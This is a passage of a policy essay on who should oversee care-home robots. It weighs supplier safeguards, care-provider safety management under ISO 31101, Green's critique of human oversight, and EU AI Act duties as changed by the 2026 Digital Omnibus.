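Engineers can only build safeguards against hazards they have thought of. The MoveCare team tested its robot in a laboratory, in a flat for nine days and with residents of a Spanish care facility, but still missed the combination of conditions that woke a man twice in one night. Other combinations will occur in care homes, because residents with dementia may do things no tester thought of, such as hanging a cardigan over the sensor that triggers the protective stop.

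The supplier also has an interest in how people interpret a fault. Its engineers see the logs first and help to decide whether the robot was defective or the resident was in the wrong place. In MoveCare, the resident often was in the wrong place, and the explanation was honest. A company seeking to renew its contract might give the same explanation falsely, and a home without the logs could not tell. Even an honest explanation may restore trust without making the robot safer. The man whom the robot had woken twice later gave it top marks for feeling safe, though in his case the team had also fixed the fault.

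Supporters of built-in safeguards reply that no other overseer foresees everything either, and that suppliers can learn faster than homes can. Once engineers understand a failure in one home, they can send a software update to every robot of that model, whereas a carer can pass the same lesson on only to her colleagues. As for the conflict of interest, Kim and colleagues argue that separate safeguards allow independent auditing. An outside tester could put a dummy in the robot's path or ask it for the wrong tablets a hundred times without needing to understand the model inside.

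This reply is convincing for faults that recur and appear in the logs. It is weaker for a privacy failure that raises no alarm, or for harm to a resident who can't describe what happened, because the supplier may never hear of either. An event recorder could preserve some of the evidence, but the supplier will often control the recorder too. Independent testing also depends on the supplier, which has little reason to give testers access unless a customer's contract or the law requires it.

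## The case for oversight by the organisation that runs the home

The care provider could demand independent testing in a contract, and it also controls most of the conditions the robot works in. It writes the rota that puts a carer behind a closed bathroom door while the robot serves the evening drinks. It decides where the hoists stand, who gets training, whether night rounds continue once there are fall sensors, and whether the supplier may install an update at midnight or must wait until someone can check the settings. Supporters of oversight by the care provider argue that most failures begin with decisions like these, which neither a carer nor an engineer can change.

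Some robot specialists agree that safety takes more than a good machine. Nakabo (2019), in *A Standard for Safety Management of Personal Care Robots*, argues that it also depends on how users operate and manage the robot. Japan's robot industry association, 日本ロボット工業会 (2021), in *生活支援ロボットを安全に運用するためのルールに関する国際標準化*, warns that the risk can rise above an acceptable level when people use a robot outside the purposes and limits its maker sets. The Chaozhou court reasoned similarly when it held the restaurant partly responsible for its precautions. But few studies record failures of care robots, so the claim that most failures begin with the care provider rests on judgement rather than data.

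### Green's argument against relying on a human overseer

The best-known argument for moving oversight up to the institution concerns software used by governments, such as tools that advise judges on pretrial release. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee such algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green objects that all of them assume people can provide this oversight.

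Most of the evidence suggests that people oversee automated systems poorly. They tend to defer to the system, which psychologists call automation bias. They overlook problems it does not flag and follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override their risk-assessment software, but typically for the worse, by detaining people it recommended for release. Explaining the software's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. The job is also hard because agencies buy algorithms that predict better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

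Green then argues that a safeguard that does not work is worse than none, because it makes a flawed tool look acceptable and shifts blame to people lower in the organisation. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Because the chief and the vendors chose to put such a system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the officers. This is the moral crumple zone that Elish describes, but Green uses it to argue for a different kind of rule.

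Under that rule, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing. It would have to show that the use crosses no "red line", such as violating fundamental rights; that the decision does not depend too heavily on human discretion; and that the algorithm has passed rigorous and open tests. If the plan relies on human overseers, the agency would need experiments showing that people can oversee the algorithm effectively, ideally with lay people first and then with practitioners. It would also need a plan for monitoring the overseers after adoption, for instance by tracking how often they override the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

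### From government algorithms to care robots

Green notes that much of the analysis also applies outside government, but the evidence fits some care robots better than others. The evidence is about people who judge an algorithm's prediction at the moment it is made. A carer who sees a delivery robot wedged against a hoist has no prediction to judge, so the failures of police officers and judges are a poor guide to whether she will step in. A carer who relies on a fall sensor is much closer to Green's cases. If the sensor misses a fall, nothing prompts her to check, and automation bias makes her less likely to check unprompted.

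The test of discretion applies well to care robots. Carrying linen follows fixed rules, so a robot that does it reliably needs only light supervision. Persuading a reluctant resident to eat depends on who she is and how she feels that day. By Green's reasoning, a home should not give that task to a robot, even with a carer assigned to oversee it. Red lines also apply. A bedroom camera that never fails still films a resident undressing, and better oversight would only make it harder for her to argue that the camera should not be there.

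A single home cannot run a programme of laboratory experiments, but it can ask the supplier for test results and try the robot on one corridor with the staff who will oversee it. For example, the manager could disable a fall sensor in an empty room and measure how long the night shift takes to notice. If nobody notices by morning, the manager knows that the home cannot count on staff to catch that fault.

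Public approval is the hardest part of Green's proposal to apply to a private care home, because the home has no city council above it. Residents and relatives could review the manager's justification, but they depend on the home and may see only what the manager shows them. If nobody outside the management has to approve the robot, the care provider reviews its own justification, which is only half of what Green proposes.

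### ISO 31101 and the home's responsibility

ISO 31101, *Robotics — Application services provided by service robots — Safety management systems requirements* (2023), sets out in detail what an organisation should do when it runs a service robot among the public. It grew out of a Japanese standard. *New JIS as Safety Standards for Robot Services Established* (2019), an announcement by the Japanese research institute AIST, names nursing-care facilities among the places where such rules would apply. Japan then proposed its standard to ISO and led the working group. In March 2026 it replaced its own standard with JIS Y 1001:2026, an unaltered translation of ISO 31101.

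The standard does not change the law. *Requirements for safety management system of robot service using service robots* (2019), the earlier Japanese version from the Japanese Standards Association, states this explicitly in its introduction. The standard also does not replace ISO 13482, which covers the robot's design. The standard deals with the safety of users and bystanders, so a home that wants to manage privacy controls in the same way has to add them itself.

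In the final draft, ISO gives "overall responsibility" for the service, including safety, to the organisation that plans and provides it. In a care home, that organisation is the care provider, even if it hires another company to run the robot, because outsourced work stays within the scope of its safety management. A home that connects the robot to its own lifts and nurse-call system may also take on some of the supplier's duties, because an organisation that does its own system integration must, where necessary, certify that the result meets the relevant safety standards. Trials count as a service, so a home must have safety management in place even when the supplier lends it the robot free for a month.

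### The cycle, clause by clause

ISO 31101 follows the plan-do-check-act cycle that many management standards share. Its clauses are general, so it helps to picture a 60-bed home that wants to lease one robot to carry meals and drinks to the 20 residents who eat in their rooms.

Planning starts with establishing who has authority. Clause 5 covers leadership, safety policy, and roles, responsibilities and authorities. ISO defines top management as the people who direct the organisation at the highest level and can delegate authority and provide resources. If the home belongs to a chain and only head office can add hours to the rota, the local manager cannot fill the top management role alone.

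Clause 6 divides the safety risk assessment into preparation, analysis and evaluation. To prepare, the home would gather the supplier's safety information and walk the robot's route at mealtimes. In the analysis, it would work out who could be harmed, how badly and how easily, and in the evaluation it would decide which risks it must reduce. One way to reduce a risk is to limit who may use the robot. ISO's examples of such limits include age, skill and disease. Our home might decide that a carer always takes drinks to residents with swallowing difficulties, because a thin drink on the wrong tray could choke them. The clause also covers changes, which in this home would include moving the dining room or accepting new software.

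The "do" part of the cycle covers clauses 7 and 8. ISO defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve the intended result. A night worker who can halt the robot and push it clear of a door has shown competence, which a signature on a training sheet does not prove. Clause 8.4 covers emergencies, so the home would have to decide where the robot goes when the fire alarm sounds and who moves it if the power fails. Clause 8.5 covers hazardous events, including those that end without harm, and under it the home sets out how staff escalate problems.

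Clause 9 sets out three layers of checking. The home first monitors performance. ISO suggests counting, among other things, the hours of operation without an accident, near misses ("near-hits" in the standard), suggestions for improvement and emergency tests. A month without a near miss may mean that the robot ran smoothly, or that staff were too busy to report anything. The robot's log can help show which. If it contains 40 protective stops outside the dining room and the staff reported none, the home has a reporting problem. An internal audit, which an outside party may carry out, then examines whether the home follows its own rules. Finally, in the management review, the results go to the people who can pay for a change.

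Clause 10 covers how the organisation acts on what the checks find. ISO defines a corrective action as one that removes the cause of a failure to meet a requirement and prevents the failure from happening again. If the robot parks in front of a fire door, wheeling it away solves the problem for that afternoon, but the corrective action is to find out why its map allowed it to wait there and to change the map.

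### What the supplier and the home owe each other

No design removes every hazard, and ISO 31101 is mainly about managing the risks that remain. This requires the supplier to tell the home about those risks and the limits of safe use, and the home to report back what it learns about safety from operating the robot. The introduction to the Japanese edition adds that the home should ask the supplier about anything it does not understand.

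The supplier's manual might warn that the robot's sensors can miss objects less than ten centimetres high, but only the home knows that residents leave slippers in the corridor. After a month, staff might notice that the robot jolts and spills tea where carpet meets vinyl, which the supplier never saw on the smooth floor of its test hall. If the home reports this, the supplier can warn other customers before someone gets scalded.

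Sharing the work of safety between maker and user also changes who pays for it. *ソフトウェアコンソーシアムにおける安全に関する取組* (櫛引, 2019), a presentation for a Japanese certification body, describes an old pattern in which users asked for a safe robot and makers tried to build all the safety into the machine without knowing how much was enough. The robots were expensive and restricted, and few people bought them. If maker and user instead agree on the level of safety and achieve it together, the robot itself can meet a lower safety target and cost less.

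Suppliers find it attractive to replace a safety feature with a condition on how the home uses the robot, so a care provider should look closely at such conditions. Suppose the supplier leaves out a sensor that detects feet on wheelchair footrests and tells the home to keep wheelchairs out of the corridor during deliveries. The robot is cheaper, but staff must now clear the corridor three times a day. When the home is short-staffed, nobody will, and the risk returns. A home should accept such a condition only if it can meet it even on its worst shift.

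### Before the first delivery

The home needs a risk register, a list of what could go wrong with the robot and what the home is doing about it. One person should own the register. In a 60-bed home this could be the deputy manager, provided that she can halt the robot and change how staff use it. The supplier should contribute but should not own it, since it does not know the residents and has an interest in short lists. Nor should the carer who oversees the robot on a given shift, who cannot change the rota. A few entries might look like this:

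| What could go wrong | What the home does | Who makes sure of it | When to look at the entry again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot meets residents with walking frames at the dining-room door | Deliveries start after residents have sat down | Senior carer on shift | Mealtimes or seating change |
| A drink goes to a resident who cannot swallow it safely | A carer takes these drinks by hand | Nurse in charge | A resident arrives or her diet changes |
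| An update switches on image storage | Deputy manager checks the privacy settings after every update | Deputy manager | Supplier announces an update |
| Robot fails during supper | Kitchen staff have a trolley ready and a list of rooms | Kitchen manager | Kitchen staffing changes |

Some of these measures work only if the supplier cooperates, so the contract has to require it. The home needs access to the robot's logs soon after an incident, in a form it can read and without giving a reason. Otherwise it may be unable to show why an accident happened. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues say logging tools should fit existing roles and record-keeping, so that care workers can use them without a specialist.

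The supplier should also notify the home of updates in advance, list the settings they affect, and let the home choose when to install them. If an urgent security fix has to be installed immediately, the supplier should report the changes the same day.

If the robot breaks down at 5 p.m. on a Friday and the supplier promises help by 9 a.m. on the next working day, the home waits 64 hours. In that time it serves eight meals, so staff carry 160 trays by hand to the 20 residents who eat in their rooms. The home may be able to manage this, but it should check before it reassigns the kitchen porter's weekend hours.

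The home needs the right to suspend the robot without penalty. A manager who must keep paying the lease while the robot is out of use has a reason to switch it back on too early.

Before any of this, the home has to decide whether to use the robot at all. Following Green, the manager would write down what the robot is for, which tasks it will never do, and what evidence shows that staff can oversee it. The document should also state what would end the robot's use, such as a second collision with a resident. That limit is easier to set before the robot arrives, because six months later the home may have cut the staff hours the robot was supposed to save and have nobody to carry the trays if it is withdrawn.

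### What a UK workshop found

Care providers may not be able to do this work. In *Responsible and adaptive robots in care home settings*, Boudouraki, Waheed and colleagues (2025) describe a workshop they held in the United Kingdom with four older members of the public, with an average age of 70, and four professionals with experience of research in care homes. The two groups sat at separate tables so that neither would dominate. The participants tried wearable sensors, including headsets that measure brain activity, and saw four robots: Pepper, temi, the animal-like MiRo and the four-legged Spot. They then discussed a dining room where robots helped a human server take orders and carry food.

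The researchers sorted their notes using NASSS, a framework of seven kinds of reasons why health technologies succeed or fail in practice. One kind concerns the organisation that has to use the technology, and only the professionals raised points about it. They said that care homes vary greatly in size, software and division of labour, and that some belong to a centrally managed group while others are independent. Homes generally have no IT specialist, so care staff would have to learn to operate the robot, and many leave before the home has benefited from the training. The professionals also wondered who would clean and oversee the robot.

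They preferred robots to work "backstage", carrying bedsheets or moving equipment without spreading infection. They said that at meals a carer builds a relationship with the resident and weighs the resident's health against her freedom to eat what she likes. In Green's terms, this task has a high need for discretion.

The professionals said that owners and managers often have little or no background in care, even though they bear the legal responsibility if something goes wrong. The professionals refused to consider sharing data about their own stress levels, even to help allocate work more efficiently, because they expected managers to use it to cut costs.

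Eight people at one workshop cannot show how common these problems are, and Boudouraki and colleagues acknowledge that managers might have known more about regulation and long-term use. Still, the complaint identifies a weakness in the case for oversight by the care provider, because the people with authority to change the rota may not know why a carer needs ten minutes at the table. A home can reduce this problem by having carers help write the risk register and by putting someone who has done care work in charge of it.

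### Small homes and self-review

In a home with 20 beds, the manager may also cover shifts, and a management system with audits and reviews looks like too much work. ISO sells the standard for 181 Swiss francs, but the main burden is staff time. If the owner of the register spends two hours a month on it, three people meet for two hours every quarter to review it, and 25 staff plus eight newcomers each need an hour of training, the first year takes 81 hours. A robot that saves 20 minutes a day saves about 122 hours a year, so managing it would use up about two-thirds of the time it saves.

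Supporters of ISO 31101 can reply that a home does not need a separate system. ISO allows an organisation to merge robot safety into its existing procedures, and care homes already have to satisfy accreditation and audit requirements. ISO/IEC's *Harmonized approach for management system standards* (2021) gives such standards the same clause numbers and much of the same text, so a home that already follows one of them will recognise the layout. Several organisations can also meet the requirements of ISO 31101 together, as long as they cover all of them. A chain could employ one safety manager for ten homes, and independent homes could share an auditor.

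Sharing answers part of the objection. It saves time on registers, audits and reviews, but every home still has to train its own staff and respond to its own emergencies. A safety manager who covers ten homes also may not know that one of them has moved its dining room. If a home cannot find time even for a one-page register, Green's argument implies that it should not use the robot until it can.

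The other objection is that a care provider that profits from the robot is reviewing itself. It may have signed a three-year lease, advertised the robot to families and cut a staff post because of it. A review that finds the robot unsafe would call those decisions into question. Green's examples should worry supporters of oversight by the provider, because in them the leaders of institutions adopted flawed tools and then blamed their staff.

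One reply is that the care provider has the most to lose. If a resident breaks a hip, the owners may face a claim, an inspection and empty beds, so they have good reason to find the fault first. Another is that an outside auditor, who did not buy the robot, can examine the records. But fear of liability works best for visible injuries, and much less well for images of a resident that nobody knows the robot has stored. The auditor also works on the home's behalf, and partly checks whether the home has followed a safety policy that its own management wrote. The auditor may find that the policy is weak or that the manager ignored a warning, but cannot make the manager switch the robot off.

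## The case for legal duties enforced by public authorities

Unlike an auditor, a public authority can order the home to stop using the robot. It can also make the supplier take every robot of that model off the market.

Supporters of legal duties begin with a care home resident's weak position. She may move in at short notice after a fall and take the first free bed. Few people compare homes by their robots then, and those who try learn little, because a visitor can't test a protective stop or see which images the robot stores. Once she lives there, leaving means finding another bed and losing the carers who know her. If she has dementia, she may be unable to describe what went wrong.

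Most other safeguards depend on someone agreeing to them. Care homes do not have to follow ISO 31101. A home with 20 beds can ask for access to the robot's logs, but a supplier with a thousand customers can refuse and lose little business. Competition may make this worse, since a supplier that fits an extra sensor can lose the sale to a cheaper rival without one. A legal duty binds the home and both suppliers, whether or not they would have agreed to it in a contract.

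The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out such duties in detail and reserves the strictest for AI systems it classes as "high-risk". It gives both the supplier (the "provider") and the home (the "deployer") part of the work of human oversight.

### What the supplier must make possible

*Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires a supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The supplier can build oversight measures into the robot, specify measures for the home to carry out, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

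The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system in a safe state. For a delivery robot, these requirements would cover the stop handset and readable display that carers need, and a manual listing the obstacles the sensors miss.

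Article 14 only requires the supplier to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, their tendency to defer to the machine. Green found that even training does not eliminate this tendency. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act neglects design and context as causes of the bias because it concentrates on suppliers. A warning in the manual will not do much for a night worker who has already answered fifteen false alarms and is deciding whether to answer another.

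Article 14 can therefore give a carer a working stop button and a clear view of the robot's state, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. But the supplier does not set staff schedules, so Article 14 cannot ensure that the carer is rested or free to intervene.

### What the home must do

Article 26 sets out the home's duties as the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must follow the supplier's instructions for using the system and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the supplier or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products.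 An employer must also tell staff and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

These duties match much of what carers in the interview studies asked for. A carer named as overseer lacks authority if her manager forbids her to halt the robot at dinner, and lacks competence if her manager gives her no training. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many companies, when asked who provides human oversight, point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. In a care home, such a chart might show that the deputy manager is responsible for the robot without showing whether anyone on the night shift can stop it.

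Breaking Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for a small company, whichever is lower). But the article leaves the care home free to organise its own resources and does not define "necessary support". An inspector would have to judge whether one carer with 20 residents and a robot has enough support, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

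These duties do not yet apply to any care home. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they begin on 2 December 2027 for systems listed by use in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

### What changed in July 2026

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in products covered by Section A laws, such as medical devices, must satisfy both the product law and the Act. For products covered by Section B laws, such as cars and aircraft, very little of the Act applies directly, and lawmakers write similar requirements into the product law instead. Machinery used to be in Section A.

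The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to Section B on 27 July 2026 by deleting the old entry and adding the Machinery Regulation, the EU's new safety law for machines. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), this law replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027.

After the move, only three parts of the AI Act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products: the rule that decides which systems are high-risk, a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and the closing provisions on matters such as transition and review. Articles 14 and 26 do not apply. The article on testing lets member states permit trials that check whether a system meets the high-risk requirements, and such a trial could take place in a care home.

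The supplier's duties are due to return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation's Annex III through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it issues under powers granted by a law. These acts must reflect the "relevant requirements" of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains Article 14. The Omnibus does not specify which requirements are relevant, so the Commission has some choice. The acts must also reflect Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, which cover quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a delegated act within two months, or four if either extends the period.

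The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028 but could apply earlier. The AI Act's own high-risk rules for Section A products start on that date. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery suppliers will get no more time than medical device suppliers.

The delegated acts may be late, and the Omnibus provides no fallback if they are. The technical standards behind the AI Act have already been delayed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The Omnibus lets machinery suppliers rely on AI Act standards until the Machinery Regulation has its own, but most of the AI Act standards do not exist yet.

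### The duty that did not move

The Omnibus leaves out Article 26 of the AI Act. It takes only Articles 17 and 19 from the same section, and both bind suppliers. The Commission would struggle to add the missing duty by itself, because Annex III of the Machinery Regulation governs how manufacturers design and build machines, not who watches a robot in use.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection for machinery as moved rather than dropped. That is fair for the supplier's duties, but the home's duties have gone. Once the delegated acts apply, the supplier of a delivery robot with high-risk AI should have to make oversight possible, but no equivalent AI rule will require the home to carry it out.

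Suppose the supplier provides a stop handset, a clear display and a manual that calls for a trained overseer on every shift, but the care home leaves the handset in a drawer and trains nobody. Under Article 26, an authority could have acted against the home for ignoring the instructions and failing to assign a competent overseer. The new arrangement places no AI duties on the home, and the supplier has already met its own.

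Other laws still apply to the home. Data protection law, which the Omnibus leaves in place, governs what the robot records. Workplace safety law requires an employer to provide safe equipment and training, though its purpose is to protect staff. National care law protects residents, but it differs from country to country and usually has no specific provisions on robots. After an accident, a court might also count the home's failure to follow the manual against it when deciding who pays. None of these amounts to a duty to have a competent person, with authority to intervene, watching this particular machine.

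Privacy controls could also be weakened. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including privacy, while the Omnibus requires the Commission to add "health and safety requirements" to the Machinery Regulation. A robot that stores images of a resident undressing may injure nobody, so it is unclear whether the new requirements will cover the overseer's ability to notice and stop it. The Commission must keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act, which is a good argument for including privacy, but the delegated acts will determine whether it is included.

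### Which robots count as high-risk

All of this concerns high-risk AI, which many care robots may not contain. A machine's AI is high-risk only if EU law requires an outside body to assess the safety of that category of product and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself.

A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples, including AI-based collision detection in machinery, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Software that recommends music in a connected toy does not qualify. The Omnibus added that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or user assistance is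 not a safety component. On a care robot, software that recognises a walking frame and brakes would be a safety component, but software that picks the quickest order for deliveries probably would not.

The requirement for outside assessment excludes far more robots. The relevant machinery categories cover safety functions based on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. Manufacturers' associations complained that this phrase had no settled meaning. Its definition could determine whether the categories include a robot whose vision software was trained in the factory to recognise people but does not continue learning in the home. A robot that stops for people using a conventional laser scanner and fixed rules falls outside these categories, even if it can hold a sophisticated conversation.

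In a memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), the UK government says it expects few machines to qualify, based on discussions with industry rather than a count of products. It also interprets the law to mean that a machine outside the listed categories is not high-risk under this route. The Omnibus may therefore have removed a duty that would never have applied to most delivery robots now in use. The change matters more for the robots that suppliers are developing, which rely on learned vision to move among people.

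The table sorts four kinds of robot by the rules that will govern their oversight.

| Robot | Main regime | What the supplier owes | What the home owes | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot that uses high-risk AI to avoid people | Machinery Regulation | AI requirements expected to reflect Article 14 | No duty under Article 26 | By 2 August 2028 |
| Therapeutic robot with high-risk AI, sold as a medical device | Medical device law and the AI Act | Article 14 | Article 26 | From 2 August 2028 |
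| Robot that reads emotions from faces or voices | AI Act, Annex III | Article 14 | Article 26 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Talking companion with no high-risk AI | AI Act, Article 50 | Make clear that people are dealing with AI | No duty under Article 26 | Since 2 August 2026 |

The therapeutic robot's legal status depends largely on what its supplier says it is for. A furry robot sold as a companion is not a medical device. If the supplier sells the same robot as a treatment for agitation in dementia, it may become one, and if the device also needs outside assessment, its AI can be high-risk. The Omnibus lets the Commission relax some AI Act requirements for products in Section A where the product law already gives equal protection. That power covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so a home using the high-risk version will still need a competent overseer under Article 26.

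Under the EU's AI Act, a robot performs emotion recognition if it infers emotions from biometric data such as facial images. Inferring that a resident is upset from her trembling voice would probably count, but inferring it from a transcript of her words probably would not, although she might find it just as intrusive. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists emotion recognition among high-risk uses, and among prohibited practices when it takes place at work. A care home is a workplace, so a home that buys a robot to detect when residents are sad has to make sure that it doesn't also infer carers' emotions from biometric data.

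The rule for talking companions is the only one in the table already in force. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, points out that the Omnibus did not postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. The duty is light and poorly suited to care homes, because a resident with dementia may hear the notice in the morning and believe by lunchtime that she is talking to her sister.

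One robot can appear in several rows. For example, a delivery robot might have two high-risk AI systems, one that avoids collisions and one that infers residents' emotions from their faces. The AI Act would require the home to assign a competent overseer to the emotion recognition system, but not to the collision avoidance system.

The Act's duty to support staff's "AI literacy", meaning their ability to use AI knowingly, is similarly odd, because it may require a home to do less about a riskier system. The duty covers AI systems in general, so a home with a talking companion must take some steps to help its staff understand it. Since the Omnibus weakened the duty, the home no longer has to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level. Read literally, though, even the weaker duty does not apply to high-risk AI in machinery, because it is not among the few provisions that still apply to Section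 B systems.

Fall sensors don't fit neatly into any of these categories. A wall-mounted sensor has no moving parts, so it isn't machinery, and its supplier may not sell it as a medical device. Its wireless connection makes it subject to EU radio law, which is in Section A, but under the Omnibus, an outside assessment required only because of radio interference does not make a product's AI high-risk. The high-risk rules may therefore not cover some fall sensors, even though a missed fall can kill and monitoring devices are the technology that Japanese homes use most.

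### Robots already in use

Systems that stay under the AI Act are exempt from its high-risk rules if they are already on the market when those rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers "operators", which include the care home as well as the supplier.

The European Union explains in the preamble to the Omnibus that the exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on sale, so it also covers units not yet built. If a supplier sells one emotion-reading robot in November 2027, it can keep selling that model in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A home that buys one in 2030 would have no Article 26 duties for it. Replacing the face-reading software would probably count as a significant change and end the exemption, but fitting a new tray would not.

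Suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have less leeway, and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. This could help residents of a municipal care home that uses an emotion-reading robot, but it would do little for residents of a private home that leases the same model. It would also do little for people near a delivery robot, because the AI in those robots falls mostly outside the Act.

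Similarly, a machine generally has to meet the product safety rules in force when the supplier first sold it, so new requirements in 2028 would not oblige anyone to rebuild delivery robots already in use. The rules on talking robots, however, do cover existing machines. Suppliers whose robots were on sale before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December that year to mark artificial speech so that software can recognise it.

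Homes will use exempt robots for years, because a supplier has no reason to redesign a model that sells well. A home that wants the protection of Articles 14 and 26 for such a robot will have to negotiate for it in the contract, where it has the weak bargaining position that legal duties were supposed to remedy.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

American law regulates care robots mainly by regulating the care homes that use them. Nursing homes that take payments from Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes for older people and people on low incomes, must meet federal requirements, and state inspectors are supposed to survey them at least every 15 months. A nursing home must keep residents' surroundings as free of accident hazards as possible, supervise residents adequately and respect their privacy. These requirements cover a robot much as they cover a wet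 floor or a broken hoist, whatever software the robot runs. Assisted living facilities, which offer less nursing care, mostly follow state rules that vary widely.

The Food and Drug Administration regulates a care robot as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. A robot that its maker sells to treat agitation in dementia may qualify, but one that carries trays does not.

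England also regulates care homes themselves. The Care Quality Commission registers and inspects them, and the law requires them to use safe equipment properly, employ enough competent staff, and protect residents' privacy and dignity. The Commission can attach conditions to a home's registration or cancel it. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own inspectorates.

British product law is moving towards the EU's, but without the AI Act. The Department for the Economy says that the Omnibus does not apply in Great Britain, although the government intends to align its machinery rules with the Machinery Regulation and already recognises EU safety marking. In Northern Ireland, the Machinery Regulation will apply directly from January 2027, as will the delegated acts. A home in Belfast should therefore receive a delivery robot built to the same AI requirements as one in Dublin. Since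 the Omnibus, neither home has a duty under Article 26 to appoint someone to oversee the robot.

Care inspection covers much of what Article 26 would have covered, and it applies more widely because it doesn't depend on whether the robot's AI counts as high-risk. EU countries regulate care homes too, so the gap left by the Omnibus is narrower in some countries than in others. But a general duty to provide safe equipment gives an inspector little guidance on what to ask. She can see a broken hoist, but unless she knows which records to request, she can't see that the robot ran into three people last month or that it has been storing images since its last update.

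### The argument over simplification

The argument for moving machinery to Section B is that suppliers should not have to prove the same thing twice. A robot that brakes for people falls under machinery law because it moves and under AI law because software controls when it brakes. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the European technology industry's trade association, welcomes the end of double assessment and estimates the saving for a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer at up to €600,000 in the first year. Businesses at two meetings in Belfast told the UK government that complying with both laws was their main worry.

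The figure comes from an industry lobby, which based it on a report by the German AI Association and a venture capital firm's institute, and because it is an "up to" figure, actual costs may be much lower. Even so, the cost could matter to care homes, since a supplier that spends €600,000 and sells 100 robots has to recover €6,000 from each. Small companies would find this hardest, and they may be the most willing to design for a market as specialised as care homes. There is also a safety argument, since engineers may do better work preparing one coherent file for one assessor than splitting their time between two.

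Trade unions object to the lawmakers' approach. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, which sets out the position of the European Trade Union Confederation, gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but nobody can establish afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The confederation argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The Omnibus does cite provisions that let a supplier include AI risks in its existing risk and quality management. The confederation also fears that the delegated acts will weaken the requirements, and notes that standards can explain a legal duty but cannot create one.

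The confederation describes the period until August 2028 as a limbo. This is partly right, because suppliers are designing the robots of 2028 now and don't know what the final requirements will be. But nobody lost a protection they already had, since the high-risk rules for machinery were not yet in force in July 2026 and would have begun only in August 2027 under the original timetable. The Machinery Regulation also addresses AI in the meantime, through its requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour.

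The confederation also feared that lawmakers might narrow the definition of a safety component until it excluded AI braking. That has not happened so far. Under the Omnibus, the definition still covers any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

Others think the Omnibus simplified too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls its changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has mainly given itself more time. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, and postponing them does not reduce them. This criticism has some force, because the supplier's requirements for machinery are supposed to return at much the same strength.

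Neither side of this dispute pays much attention to the care home. Double assessment was a problem for suppliers, who must show that a machine conforms. The Machinery Regulation did not require a home to appoint a competent overseer, so Article 26 duplicated nothing in it. The reasons given for the Omnibus explain why Article 14 moved to another law, but not why Article 26 stopped applying to machinery.

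Its supporters could reply that care homes are short of staff and money, that few robots would have qualified, and that care inspectors already check equipment and staffing. This is reasonable in a country with strong inspection, but weaker where inspectors rarely visit or have never assessed a robot, and residents cannot choose which inspection system covers them.

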